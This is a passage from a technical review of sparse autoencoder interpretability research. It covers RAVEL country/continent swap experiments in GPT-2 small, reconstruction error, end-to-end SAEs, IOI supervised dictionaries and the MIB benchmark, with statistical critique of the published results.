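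The country mask swapped about 0.9% of Bloom's 24,576 SAE features at layer 1 (roughly 220) and 1.3% at layer 5 (roughly 320). This is far more than one feature per concept, even if many of the swapped features were irrelevant.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) later found larger counts in Gemma-2-2B. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, they used the SAEBench version of the procedure to find country features in three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The procedure selected 12,900 features in a standard SAE, 2,828 in a top-k SAE and 3,654 in a third type. Many of these were rarely active. In the standard SAE, only 7,715 of the 12,900 were active in at least eight of the contexts that Hoang and colleagues examined.

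### What swapping everything would score

The residual-stream coordinates are meant to show how well the two facts can be separated without learning new units. But a score of 71 to 73 may reflect no separation at all rather than partial success.

Suppose that a researcher ignores the mask and replaces the whole hidden state of Paris with that of Tokyo. The model then treats the city as Tokyo. It answers "Japan" when asked for the country, which is right, and "Asia" when asked for the continent, which is wrong. But if the source is Berlin instead of Tokyo, the answers are "Germany" and "Europe", and both are right, because Paris and Berlin are on the same continent. If p is the percentage of pairs on the same continent, and the model always knows the answer for the source city, then

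score for swapping everything = (100 + p) / 2

With p = 46, the score is 73, the same as the coordinates' score at layer 5 and slightly higher than their score at layer 1.

Whether p is about 46 depends on which cities Chaudhary and Geiger used, and the paper does not list them. If 24 of the 40 cities were on one continent, 12 on a second and 4 on a third, then 24² + 12² + 4² = 736 of the 1,600 pairs would share a continent, or 46%. A more even split of 16, 12, 8 and 4 across four continents would give 480 pairs, or 30%, and swapping everything would then score only 65.

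The results put an upper limit on p. A swap between two European cities should leave the answer "Europe" in place whatever the mask does, so the share of cases in which the continent stays can hardly be lower than p. That makes p unlikely to be much above 46 to 49, but how far below that it lies is unknown.

Two patterns suggest that it is not far below. One is that the masks swap more units for the country than for the continent. Cities in the same country are also on the same continent, so at least as many pairs share a continent as share a country. If a set of units cannot separate the two facts, the best option is therefore to swap everything for the country target and nothing for the continent target. The coordinate masks come close to this, swapping 89% of coordinates for the country and 12% for the continent. This is only suggestive, because DAS also swapped 76% of its rotated coordinates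 for the country and separated the facts well.

The other pattern is that continent accuracy is nearly the same for different units. Across both layers and both targets, it is between 46 and 49% for the coordinates and between 48 and 53% for OpenAI's features. For Bloom's features at layer 5, it is 48% and 45%. If none of the units had separated the two facts, all of these accuracies would be near p. There would be no particular reason for such close agreement if each had partly separated them.

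The estimate remains an inference. Chaudhary and Geiger also ran a baseline that swapped nothing, plotted as dotted lines beside their main results. For the continent target, this baseline should score (100 + p) / 2, the same as swapping everything when the country is the target. A dotted line near 73 would confirm the estimate, but they don't report the baseline's score in the text or tables.

The value of p matters because pairs on the same continent cannot reveal whether a swap preserved the continent. If we assume that the model gets all of those pairs right, we can work out how it did on the others:

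| Units, layer 1, country target | Continent stays, all pairs | Different continents only, if p = 46 | Different continents only, if p = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 46% | 0% | 23% |
| OpenAI SAE | 51% | 9% | 30% |
| DAS | 93% | 87% | 90% |

If p is about 46, the coordinates didn't separate country from continent at all and OpenAI's SAE barely did, so saying that OpenAI's features are as good as the coordinates would mean that both failed. If p is 30, the coordinates separated the two to some extent, and matching them is at least a modest success. DAS has a large lead in either case. Using only pairs on different continents would have removed the ambiguity, because swapping everything would then score 50.

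Other researchers have reported this baseline. Huang and colleagues tested replacing the full hidden state whatever the target, which averaged about 40% across RAVEL's five kinds of entity in Llama2-7B. Their SAE did better, averaging 47 to 49%. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, also swapped the full vector when targeting a city's country in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy stayed around or below 50%, while DAS did much better in the middle layers.

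### Scores too low for entanglement to explain

The swap-everything baseline also changes how we should interpret the weaker SAEs, Bloom's and Apollo's. Chaudhary and Geiger concluded that country and continent are even more entangled in these SAEs' features than in the coordinates. But entanglement alone cannot push a score below that of swapping everything, because a mask can always choose all the features. If the features contain everything the model needs about the city, swapping them all will make the model treat Paris as Tokyo, however badly they mix country and continent.

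Bloom's SAE scored 43 at layer 1. After a country swap, the model named the source's country only 49% of the time, although a mask that selected every feature should have made it do so almost every time. Apollo's two SAEs preserved the continent in only 22% of cases at layer 5. If p is near 46, the model must have named the wrong continent for many pairs that share one. Either the SAEs' outputs had lost information about the city, or training failed to find a good mask. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the features separate the two facts.

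Chaudhary and Geiger may also have applied each of Bloom's SAEs to hidden states from a different point in the model than the one Bloom trained it on. Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream before a layer, but Chaudhary and Geiger describe all their interventions as taking place after one, and they do not mention shifting the SAEs by a layer to compensate.

### Does OpenAI's SAE differ from the coordinates?

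When the country was the target, OpenAI's SAE scored two points higher than the coordinates at layer 1 and three points lower at layer 5. With about 320 test pairs, neither difference means much.

The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n pairs is √(a(1 − a)/n). For the coordinates at layer 1, this gives 2.8 points for the continent accuracy of 46% and 1.1 points for the country accuracy of 96%. The score is the average of the two, so its standard error is

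½ × √(2.8² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.5 points

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it must exceed roughly 4 points to be significant at the 95% level. The differences between OpenAI's SAE and the coordinates, across both layers and both targets, are +2, +1, −3 and −2 points, so none is significant.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. This calculation assumes that Chaudhary and Geiger asked both questions about every test pair. If they divided the 320 pairs between the two questions, the threshold rises to about 6 points. The pairs are also not independent. Each of the 40 cities appears in about 16 pairs, so one city that the model handles badly can lower many results at once. But both methods were tested on the same kinds of pairs, and comparing them pair by pair could have reduced the noise.

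Chanin (2026) measured another source of noise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running the SAEBench version of the RAVEL test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with different random seeds. The disentangle score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Cause and isolation each varied by almost 2 points, so a run that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. This suggests that random variation in mask training matters little when there is plenty of data, but it gives little indication of how the GPT-2 scores would change with a different set of 40 cities.

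Despite the equal scores, OpenAI's SAE changed the country less often than the coordinates did at layer 5, in 88% of cases against 97%, a gap of more than four standard errors. It partly offset this by leaving the continent unchanged slightly more often, by 4 points. Its continent accuracy was higher than that of the coordinates in all four comparisons, by 1 to 5 points. OpenAI's features may therefore separate country from continent slightly better than the coordinates do, while losing some information about the city. But each continent difference is small enough to be chance, and the four comparisons amount to only about two independent ones because the two targets mirror each other.

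The other gaps are larger than sampling error would explain. DAS scored at least 21 points above the coordinates in every comparison, and Bloom's SAE scored 9 or 10 points below them at layer 5.

### An inconsistency in the Apollo results

Some of the figures for Apollo's SAEs are inconsistent. In a test without swaps, Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the city's hidden state with each SAE's reconstruction and checked whether the model still gave the correct country and continent. With the e2e+ds SAE at layer 1, the model answered 1% of the country prompts correctly and none of the continent prompts. Yet the same SAE has a country accuracy of 86% in the swaps that target the country and 82% in those that target the continent.

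The 82% is especially odd because the correct answer in those swaps is still the base city's country. If the reconstruction destroys the information about Paris's country when all the features come from Paris, it should not preserve that information when a third of the active features come from Tokyo.

The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake in the separate check or in the table. The gap could also arise if the swaps added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the hidden state and the check did not. But Bloom's SAE has a country accuracy of about 50% in the swaps at layer 1, close to its accuracy in the check, which suggests that those swaps did not add the error back. Other inconsistencies also point to a mistake. The main results list the same reconstruction errors for Apollo's SAEs on the layer 1 continent data as for layer 5, while the appendix gives different values for layer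 1. For layer 5, the column labels for the two Apollo SAEs are reversed between the main results and the appendix.

The paper's only version, which Chaudhary and Geiger submitted on 5 September 2024, does not discuss the inconsistency. Apollo's results at layer 1 deserve little weight until someone reproduces them. The label mix-up at layer 5 makes almost no difference because the two SAEs score nearly the same there. The comparison of OpenAI's SAE, the coordinates and DAS does not depend on these figures.

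### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one small model and one pair of facts. The pair is unusual because a city's country determines its continent. Whenever the two cities are on different continents, a successful swap leaves the model with a geographically impossible combination, such as a Japanese city in Europe. Features that are hard to use for separating country from continent might still separate facts that vary more freely, such as a city's language and latitude. Chaudhary and Geiger hoped to test more attributes in larger models with more factual knowledge.

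The evaluation also uses the same cities for training and testing, to give the SAEs the best chance of success. This may have helped DAS most, because its learned rotation can fit particular cities more easily than a mask can. RAVEL includes a stricter setting that trains a method on half of the cities and tests it on cities it has never seen.

Results from Llama2-7B suggest that DAS need not depend much on having seen the cities in training. Huang and colleagues trained DAS on that model to change one attribute and preserve the others. It averaged 73% on unseen cities and 71% on training cities with new prompts. However, they had 800 cities, and 20 training cities might not be enough for DAS to learn a rotation that generalises.

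The prompt also places five example sentences, all about countries or all about continents, before the final city, so the city's hidden state may already reflect which question is coming. DAS could then score well by finding directions that matter only after sentences about countries, rather than directions that carry the country. A bare prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" avoids this problem because the question comes after the city and cannot affect its hidden state. The concern is smaller at layer 1, where DAS already scored 94, because the model has had only two layers to combine the city with the earlier text.

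## Does the failure lie in the features or in the reconstruction?

Swapping SAE features replaces some of Paris's features with Tokyo's, as intended, but it also removes from the hidden state whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the model then names the wrong continent, the same features may encode both country and continent, or the SAE's reconstruction may have lost the continent before the swap.

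### Adding the error back

Marks and colleagues wrote the hidden state as the SAE's output plus its reconstruction error:

x = x̂ + ε

A researcher can compute ε = x − x̂ before an edit and add it back afterwards. If x̂′ is the SAE's output after the swap, the model then receives

x̂′ + ε = x + (x̂′ − x̂)

This is the original hidden state plus the change that the swapped features make. If the swap changes no features, the model receives exactly x. Karvonen and colleagues do this in some of the other SAEBench tests, so that any change in behaviour comes from the edited features.

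The drawback is that ε comes from the base prompt and may still carry the old fact. Suppose that later layers read the country along one direction, where a positive value means France and a negative value means Japan. Paris has a value of 10 and Tokyo has −10. The result of swapping every feature depends on how much of this value the SAE reconstructs:

| Share reconstructed | Value after the swap | Value with Paris's error added back |
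|---|---|---|
| 90% | −9 | −9 + 1 = −8 |
| 60% | −6 | −6 + 4 = −2 |
| 40% | −4 | −4 + 6 = 2 |

In the last row, the features favor the right answer, but the error outweighs them and the model outputs "France". But the swap should leave the continent unchanged, and Paris's error helps preserve it even if no feature represents it. In the RAVEL test, Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error back made swaps less likely to change the targeted fact. This often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they left the error out.

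Marks and colleagues instead kept each error in their circuits as a separate unit, called an error node. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance of the vectors, yet removing the error nodes in the residual stream made the circuits perform much worse. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that an error node is often among the largest contributors to a result. Error nodes can be used to measure how much of a behaviour depends on information the SAE missed, but not to identify that information.

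Chaudhary and Geiger describe no step that adds the error back, and their scores suggest that they left it out. With the error included, a mask that swapped nothing would leave the model's answers unchanged. When the continent is the target, this mask would score at least 50, because the answers about the country would all stay correct. But Bloom's SAE scored 45 at layer 1, and Apollo's two SAEs scored about 40 at layer 5. It seems more likely that the model received only the reconstruction than that training chose masks that did worse than swapping nothing.

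### What the SAEs lose at each layer

Chaudhary and Geiger ran a test without swaps, in which they gave the model the SAE's reconstruction of the city's hidden state. This directly measures how much information the reconstruction loses. The squared errors below come from the country prompts, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Layer | Bloom: squared error | Bloom: country | Bloom: continent | OpenAI: squared error | OpenAI: country | OpenAI: continent |
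|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 401 | 94 | 89 | 103 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 551 | 56 | 47 | 152 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 698 | 53 | 54 | 217 | 96 | 91 |
| 3 | 876 | 71 | 78 | 330 | 92 | 89 |
| 4 | 890 | 79 | 90 | 449 | 92 | 88 |
| 5 | 937 | 77 | 86 | 644 | 88 | 90 |
| 6 | 1,178 | 79 | 78 | 840 | 81 | 74 |
| 7 | 4,641 | 88 | 77 | 1,219 | 79 | 70 |
| 8 | 19,557 | 86 | 76 | 1,728 | 86 | 90 |
| 9 | 27,878 | 67 | 51 | 2,305 | 91 | 96 |
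| 10 | 532,813 | 23 | 3 | 3,297 | 97 | 98 |
| 11 | 846,887 | 100 | 100 | 4,834 | 100 | 100 |

Before rounding, the country figures are all multiples of 1/112 and the continent figures are all multiples of 1/128. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore probably used about 112 prompts for country and 128 for continent, so differences of a few points mean little.

At layer 11, both SAEs have their largest errors but keep 100% of the model's knowledge, probably because the model doesn't use the city's hidden state after that point. The model predicts the country from the last token of the prompt, "of", and only an attention block can move information there from the city. Layer 11 is the last layer, so replacing the city's hidden state with any other vector would not change the answer.

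A weaker version of the same effect probably explains why OpenAI's SAE seems to recover after layer 7 while its squared error keeps growing. A reconstruction does less harm once the model has copied the necessary information to later tokens.

This makes the result for Bloom's SAE at layer 10 surprising. Only one attention block is left to read the city token, yet the model loses almost all of its continent answers. If the model had already copied most of the information from that token, a reconstruction that only left some information out would do little damage. Bloom's reconstruction may therefore contain something that disrupts the last layer. Its squared error is about 160 times that of OpenAI's SAE.

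Such a large error is hard to reconcile with Bloom's test in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, where inserting the SAEs raised the prediction loss on ordinary text only modestly. An average over ordinary text can hide damage to the model's recall of particular facts, but the city experiment may also have given these SAEs hidden states from the wrong side of a layer. The layer 10 result may be due more to how the experiment applied Bloom's SAE than to the SAE itself.

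### Training an SAE on the model's output

Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions also worsens the predictions of large models. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a finding that inserting a top-k SAE's output into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. One possible cause is that standard SAE training doesn't account for what later layers use.

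Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, introduced Apollo's end-to-end SAEs to address this. During training, they inserted the SAE's output, ran the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and minimised

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ fᵢ

Here y is the original next-token probabilities and ŷ is the probabilities with the SAE inserted. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two match and grows the more they differ. The constant φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

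This loss doesn't require x̂ to resemble x, so the SAE could get the right predictions through computations the model doesn't normally perform. With this loss, the hidden states at later layers were much further from the originals than with standard SAEs. The "e2e+ds" version (for "downstream") therefore adds a penalty for squared errors at all later layers, which brought those errors close to those of standard SAEs.

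They compared three SAEs that read the stream before layer 6 and did similar damage to GPT-2 small's predictions:

| Training | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end (e2e) | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers (e2e+ds) | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training roughly halved the number of active features needed, though it took 2 to 3.5 times as long. In automated scoring, the e2e+ds features were at least as interpretable as the standard ones.

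In the city experiment, Apollo's SAEs had large squared errors but kept much of the model's knowledge:

| SAE | Layer 5: squared error | Layer 5: country / continent kept | Layer 9: squared error | Layer 9: country / continent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 644 | 88% / 90% | 2,305 | 91% / 96% |
| Apollo e2e | 2,383 | 84% / 76% | 5,277 | 95% / 95% |
| Apollo e2e+ds | 2,354 | 83% / 61% | 2,570 | 88% / 91% |

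At layer 5, the e2e SAE has almost four times the squared error of OpenAI's SAE but keeps nearly as much knowledge of countries. At layer 9, it has more than twice the error and does about as well overall. Chaudhary and Geiger took the layer 5 results as weak evidence that end-to-end training helps preserve what the model can do.

End-to-end training did not help separate the two facts, since both Apollo SAEs scored only 44 at layer 5. On SAEBench, Karvonen likewise found that end-to-end SAEs matched others on prediction loss but scored notably lower on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that they might represent the model's computations more faithfully, but in a form that is harder to interpret with current tests. This explanation is less convincing for RAVEL, which scores the model's answers rather than the readability of the features.

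### Do SAE errors do more harm than random ones?

SAE reconstruction errors can change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, a forum post from March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's hidden states with either their reconstructions from Bloom's SAEs or random points at the same distance from the original states. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's hidden state, and shrinkage did not explain it. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

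Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the squared error further may not make them more faithful. A commenter offered a more favourable explanation. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction that later layers use. A random error of length 30 typically changes the component along such a direction by about 30/√768 ≈ 1.1, which may have little effect on the model's output. An error of the same length along that direction changes the component by 30. So an SAE with the right decoder directions could still do more harm than random noise if it got the feature activations slightly wrong, because its errors would lie along directions that later layers use.

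Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the random points were an unfair comparison because real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. They instead shifted the hidden state along the difference between two other tokens' hidden states, or between two artificial hidden states with the same pattern of variation as real ones. The SAE errors generally had effects similar to those of these shifts. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, later wrote that Gurnee's effect disappears with such a baseline, which is a slightly stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim's results support.

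Another test suggests that reconstructions are fairly normal inputs for GPT-2. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved hidden states step by step towards a target and recorded when the model's response rose most steeply. This typically happened after 41.1 steps towards a real hidden state, 41.5 towards a reconstruction of one, and 52.5 towards a random target.

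The errors can still do harm. They do about as much damage as the new baseline, which takes equally long steps in directions where hidden states normally vary, and such steps can change a fact. Engels and colleagues also found that the errors are far from random noise. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear function of the hidden state could predict about half of the error vector, which suggests that SAEs consistently miss certain directions. This strengthens the worry that adding the error back may restore the old fact.

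Lee and Heimersheim also stretched the errors of Apollo's SAEs and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The effect stayed small up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. If Chaudhary and Geiger's figures are squared lengths, as their formula implies, Apollo's e2e error at the same point in the model has a length of about 49 (√2,383), compared with 25 for OpenAI's SAE. End-to-end training may therefore produce errors about as large as they can be without much effect on predictions, leaving little room for the further change that a swap makes. This could help explain why these SAEs keep most of the city knowledge but do badly in swaps, though it is only a guess.

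When Lee and Heimersheim added SAE features that were not active in the text, features from end-to-end SAEs affected the output no more than features from standard ones. This surprised them, because end-to-end training is supposed to find the directions that matter most to predictions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated hidden states towards different directions without changing the states' length, and confirmed that models are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

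### How much of the shortfall reconstruction explains

The average of the country and continent percentages in the test without swaps is a rough ceiling for each SAE's disentangle score. Even if the features separated country and continent perfectly, the model should not answer correctly much more often than it does with an unedited reconstruction. The table compares this ceiling with the actual score when the country is the target, leaving out Apollo's inconsistent results at layer 1.

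| SAE | Layer | Ceiling | Actual score | Lost to reconstruction | Lost in the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 95 | 73 | 5 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 89 | 70 | 11 | 19 |
| Bloom | 1 | 52 | 43 | 48 | 9 |
| Bloom | 5 | 81 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| Apollo e2e | 5 | 80 | 44 | 20 | 36 |
| Apollo e2e+ds | 5 | 72 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Reconstruction error explains most of the failure of Bloom's SAE at layer 1 and about half of it at layer 5, but less of the failure of Apollo's SAEs. With Apollo's reconstructions, the model still outputs the right country in about 84% of cases, so swapping every feature should change the country about that often. The trained masks changed it in only 66% of cases, so poor mask training is probably part of the problem.

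For OpenAI's SAE, reconstruction explains the country results but not the continent results. At layer 5, the model names the right country in 88% of cases both with an unedited reconstruction and after a country swap. It names the right continent in 90% of cases before the swap and only 53% after it.

Dividing each accuracy after the swap by the accuracy before it roughly corrects for reconstruction loss, if the two kinds of failure are independent. This raises OpenAI's score to about 77 at layer 1 and 80 at layer 5. The residual-stream coordinates, which lose nothing to reconstruction, scored 71 and 73, while DAS scored 94 at both layers. So without reconstruction loss, OpenAI's features might score slightly higher than the coordinates, but the loss can explain only a minor part of their gap to DAS. Even the small advantage over the coordinates is doubtful, because adding the reconstruction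 error back lowered RAVEL scores in SAEBench.

Karvonen's experiments on Gemma-2-2B fit this division between the SAEs. Karvonen gave finished SAEs a short extra round of training to preserve the model's output as well as its hidden states. RAVEL scores rose for standard SAEs, the type Bloom trained, but fell for top-k SAEs, the type OpenAI trained. Karvonen suggests that standard SAEs have more to gain because they reconstruct less accurately and suffer from shrinkage.

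Accurate reconstruction also does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained several types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE reconstructed the data well but closely matched only 3 of the features. A top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. When some features occurred more often than others, it recovered only 43% and mostly missed the rare ones.

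## Do the results hold on other tasks and larger models?

The city experiment covers one pair of facts in one small model. Other researchers have run comparable tests on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and on several tasks in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the larger models, SAE features again did no better than residual-stream coordinates, and DAS usually beat both. On the IOI task, SAEs eventually came close to supervised features, but the test was easier in some respects.

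### Supervised dictionaries for the IOI task

Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 small, so Makelov and colleagues, who had earlier warned about illusory DAS directions, built a reference dictionary with supervision. They described each IOI sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject, whose name appears twice (John), and whether the indirect object comes first or second. Each value of each attribute gets one vector. For Mary as the indirect object, it is

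u_Mary = average activation over sentences with Mary as indirect object − average over all sentences

The reconstruction of any activation is then the overall average plus three such vectors:

â = average + u_object + u_subject + u_position

Suppose that activations have two entries and average (1, 1) over all sentences. The average is (3, 1) when Mary is the indirect object, (1, 2) when the indirect object comes first and (1, 0) when it comes second. Subtracting the overall average gives the vector (2, 0) for Mary, (0, 1) for first place and (0, −1) for second place. Ignoring the subject, the reconstruction for a sentence with Mary in first place is (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 2). Subtracting (0, 1) and adding (0, −1) moves Mary to second place and gives (3, 0).

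Makelov and colleagues did this for the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They worked on each head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and on its values and outputs, which carry what it copies. The results therefore concern 64-entry vectors with fairly narrow roles in a known mechanism, not the 768-entry residual stream.

Each edit was scored by comparing the model's prediction with the one it makes when the whole activation is taken from a counterfactual sentence that differs from the original only in the edited attribute. Supervised edits of the indirect object and the position matched this prediction more than 80% of the time. Edits of the subject's name were mostly uninformative, because the model often made the same prediction without any edit.

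### Three tests for SAEs

Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE at these places and compared both with the supervised dictionaries.

| | Task SAEs | General SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 IOI sentences | 250 million activations from OpenWebText |
| Features per SAE | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Active features | Mostly fewer than 25 | Mostly 2 to 12 |
| What the reconstruction preserves | Mostly over 80% of the preference for the right name | Mostly 40 to 90% of the benefit to ordinary text prediction |
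| Features changed per edit | 2 to 6 | Often 32 or more |

The first test measures whether the reconstruction contains the information the task needs. For sufficiency, they replaced the activation with its reconstruction and checked how much of the model's preference for the right name survived. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average and the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing the whole activation with its average. With D as the preference for the right name,

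necessity = 1 − |D_average − D_removed| / |D_average − D_normal|

GPT-2 small's normal preference is about 3.3. If using the average lowers it to 0.3, but removing the reconstruction lowers it only to 0.9 because the error still carries some of the information, the score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. Task SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised dictionaries on both measures, and general SAEs did even worse.

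The second test measures control. For each sentence, an algorithm chose a few features to remove and a few to add from the counterfactual sentence, to bring the activation as close as possible to the counterfactual one. This is more lenient than the single mask in the city experiment because the features can differ from sentence to sentence. The edits also started from the true activation, which preserved the reconstruction error. Starting from the reconstruction gave worse results.

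An edit that swapped every feature would pass trivially, so Makelov and colleagues limited how many features an edit could change and measured how much of the reconstruction it removed. With up to six changes, task SAEs could edit the position and, to a small extent, the indirect object. A supervised edit needs only one removal and one addition. General SAEs sometimes failed even with 32 changes, and their edits often removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

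As a control, the researchers trained task SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. These were much worse for editing than ordinary task SAEs, so the learned directions matter. But the random-direction SAEs were about as good as the general SAEs, which is a poor result for SAEs meant to describe the model on any text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later reported that partly random SAEs similarly did about as well as fully trained ones on a causal editing test.

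In the third test, which concerns interpretability, Makelov and colleagues scored how well a simple description, such as "the indirect object is Mary", matched the sentences on which a feature fired. The score, called F1, combines precision (how often the description is true when the feature fires) with recall (how often the feature fires when the description is true). Many features in both kinds of SAE had high scores. In task SAEs, the model used the features that scored at least 0.6, since keeping only those features often preserved much of its performance and deleting them often destroyed much of it.

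### Better SAEs changed the verdict

The first version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised features for control, but its SAEs had received little tuning. The June 2024 forum post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* reports that a wider search found SAEs trained on IOI sentences that came close to supervised features for editing. Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to turn a feature on from the estimate of its strength, beat standard ones in all cases, and top-k SAEs beat gated ones in most cases. A workshop paper on the follow-up is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. The 2025 version of the original paper describes gated and top-k SAEs as "competitive with supervised features" in disentanglement and control.

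So part of the early failure on IOI came from the particular SAEs the researchers trained. This explains the cities result less well, because the OpenAI SAE used there was already a top-k SAE and still scored no better than the coordinates. But it was trained on general web text, whereas the forum post reports success with SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence as in the test.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

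Makelov and colleagues also found two ways in which SAE features can differ from the concepts a researcher wants to change.

In feature occlusion, an SAE learns one concept but largely misses another that is also present and matters. This happens in the queries of a layer 10 head that helps copy the name to the output. These queries carry both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes the model's preference by about 0.5. Yet SAEs often learned a feature for nearly all of the 216 possible indirect objects, but never for more than 22 of the subjects. Larger dictionaries, more data and different sparsity penalties did not help.

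The likely cause is that the supervised dictionary's vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer than those for the subject. Training penalises squared error, so leaving out a vector of length 3 adds 9 to the error, while leaving out one of length 2.5 adds 6.25. To test this, Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the indirect object's vector from each activation before training an SAE. The more they subtracted, the more subjects got their own features. The absence of a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use that concept.

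Over-splitting occurs when SAEs split one simple concept into many features. The position of the indirect object has only two values, but in the same queries SAEs split it into ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small group of sentences in which the indirect object had the same position, and the groups had no clear meaning and little overlap. Deleting one feature would change the position signal in only a small share of the sentences, so a researcher who tested only that feature could badly underestimate how much the model relies on position.

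More data may not prevent feature splitting. Makelov and colleagues studied artificial activations that formed two clusters in 100 dimensions, so the obvious dictionary has two features. An SAE with 1,000 features, built from randomly drawn points, had a lower training loss than the best two-feature SAE at every sparsity penalty they tried, even when they estimated the loss for unlimited data. They added that splitting is not necessarily a failure, because the two-valued concept may not be part of the most compact description of the activations. That is a fair defence of the SAE as a way to compress activations, but splitting is still a problem for someone who wants one unit per concept.

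### MIB: the same mask on different units

*MIB* extends the comparison to larger models. Its test of causal variables uses Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 small, with tasks that include facts about cities from RAVEL, multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and IOI. It uses public SAEs for the Gemma and Llama models.

As in the city experiment, a learned binary mask selects which units to swap. MIB applies the mask to SAE features, to principal components (the perpendicular directions along which hidden states vary most), and to the coordinates of the hidden state, which it calls neurons. For most tasks the hidden state is the residual stream, so these coordinates are again not MLP neurons. DAS learns its own directions, and the simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

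Half of the RAVEL prompts are about the attribute that the swap targets, and half are about another attribute. High accuracy therefore requires both changing the targeted attribute and leaving the others unchanged. The figures are percentages averaged over layers.

| Units | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
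| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Coordinates | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| SAE features | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |

SAE features trail the coordinates by 1 to 4 points in all six columns. Each gap is small, but one would expect SAE features to do better than the coordinates if SAE training had found the model's units and the coordinates were arbitrary.

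The GPT-2 results left uncertain whether SAE features or coordinates can separate one fact from others. In Gemma, both do so to some extent for the continent, where SAE features beat the whole-vector swap by 16 points and coordinates beat it by 18. For the country, SAE features only match the whole-vector swap. Whether features can isolate a fact thus depends on the fact, even within one model and one set of SAEs.

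SAE features do worse on multiple-choice questions. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and lists four colours labelled A to D. MIB's hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Some source questions differ from the base question in both the position of the right answer and the letters, so that the two steps can be told apart. Suppose the source's right answer is second in the list and labelled Q. Swapping the source's position into the base question should make the model answer B, the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

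| Units, Gemma-2-2B | Position: average | Position: best layer | Letter: average | Letter: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Coordinates | 63 | 84 | 84 | 99 |
| SAE features | 51 | 65 | 73 | 90 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 77 | 61 | 100 |

At the best layer for position, swapping SAE features scores 12 points lower than swapping the whole vector. As with the weaker SAEs in the city experiment, this suggests that the reconstruction lost information or the mask was poorly trained, in addition to any entanglement. With about 100 training questions and 50 test questions, the gap could be due to poor training or chance. But SAE features also fell short of the whole vector on ARC, a set of school science questions with far more data, by 4 points in Gemma and 5 in Llama, so information lost in the reconstruction is a serious possibility in these larger models too.

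No method does well on addition, so this task provides little evidence about SAEs in particular. The hypothesised variable is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama, DAS averages 54, coordinates 47, SAE features 38 and the whole vector 35. In Gemma, every method performs at about chance. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that no set of directions captures.

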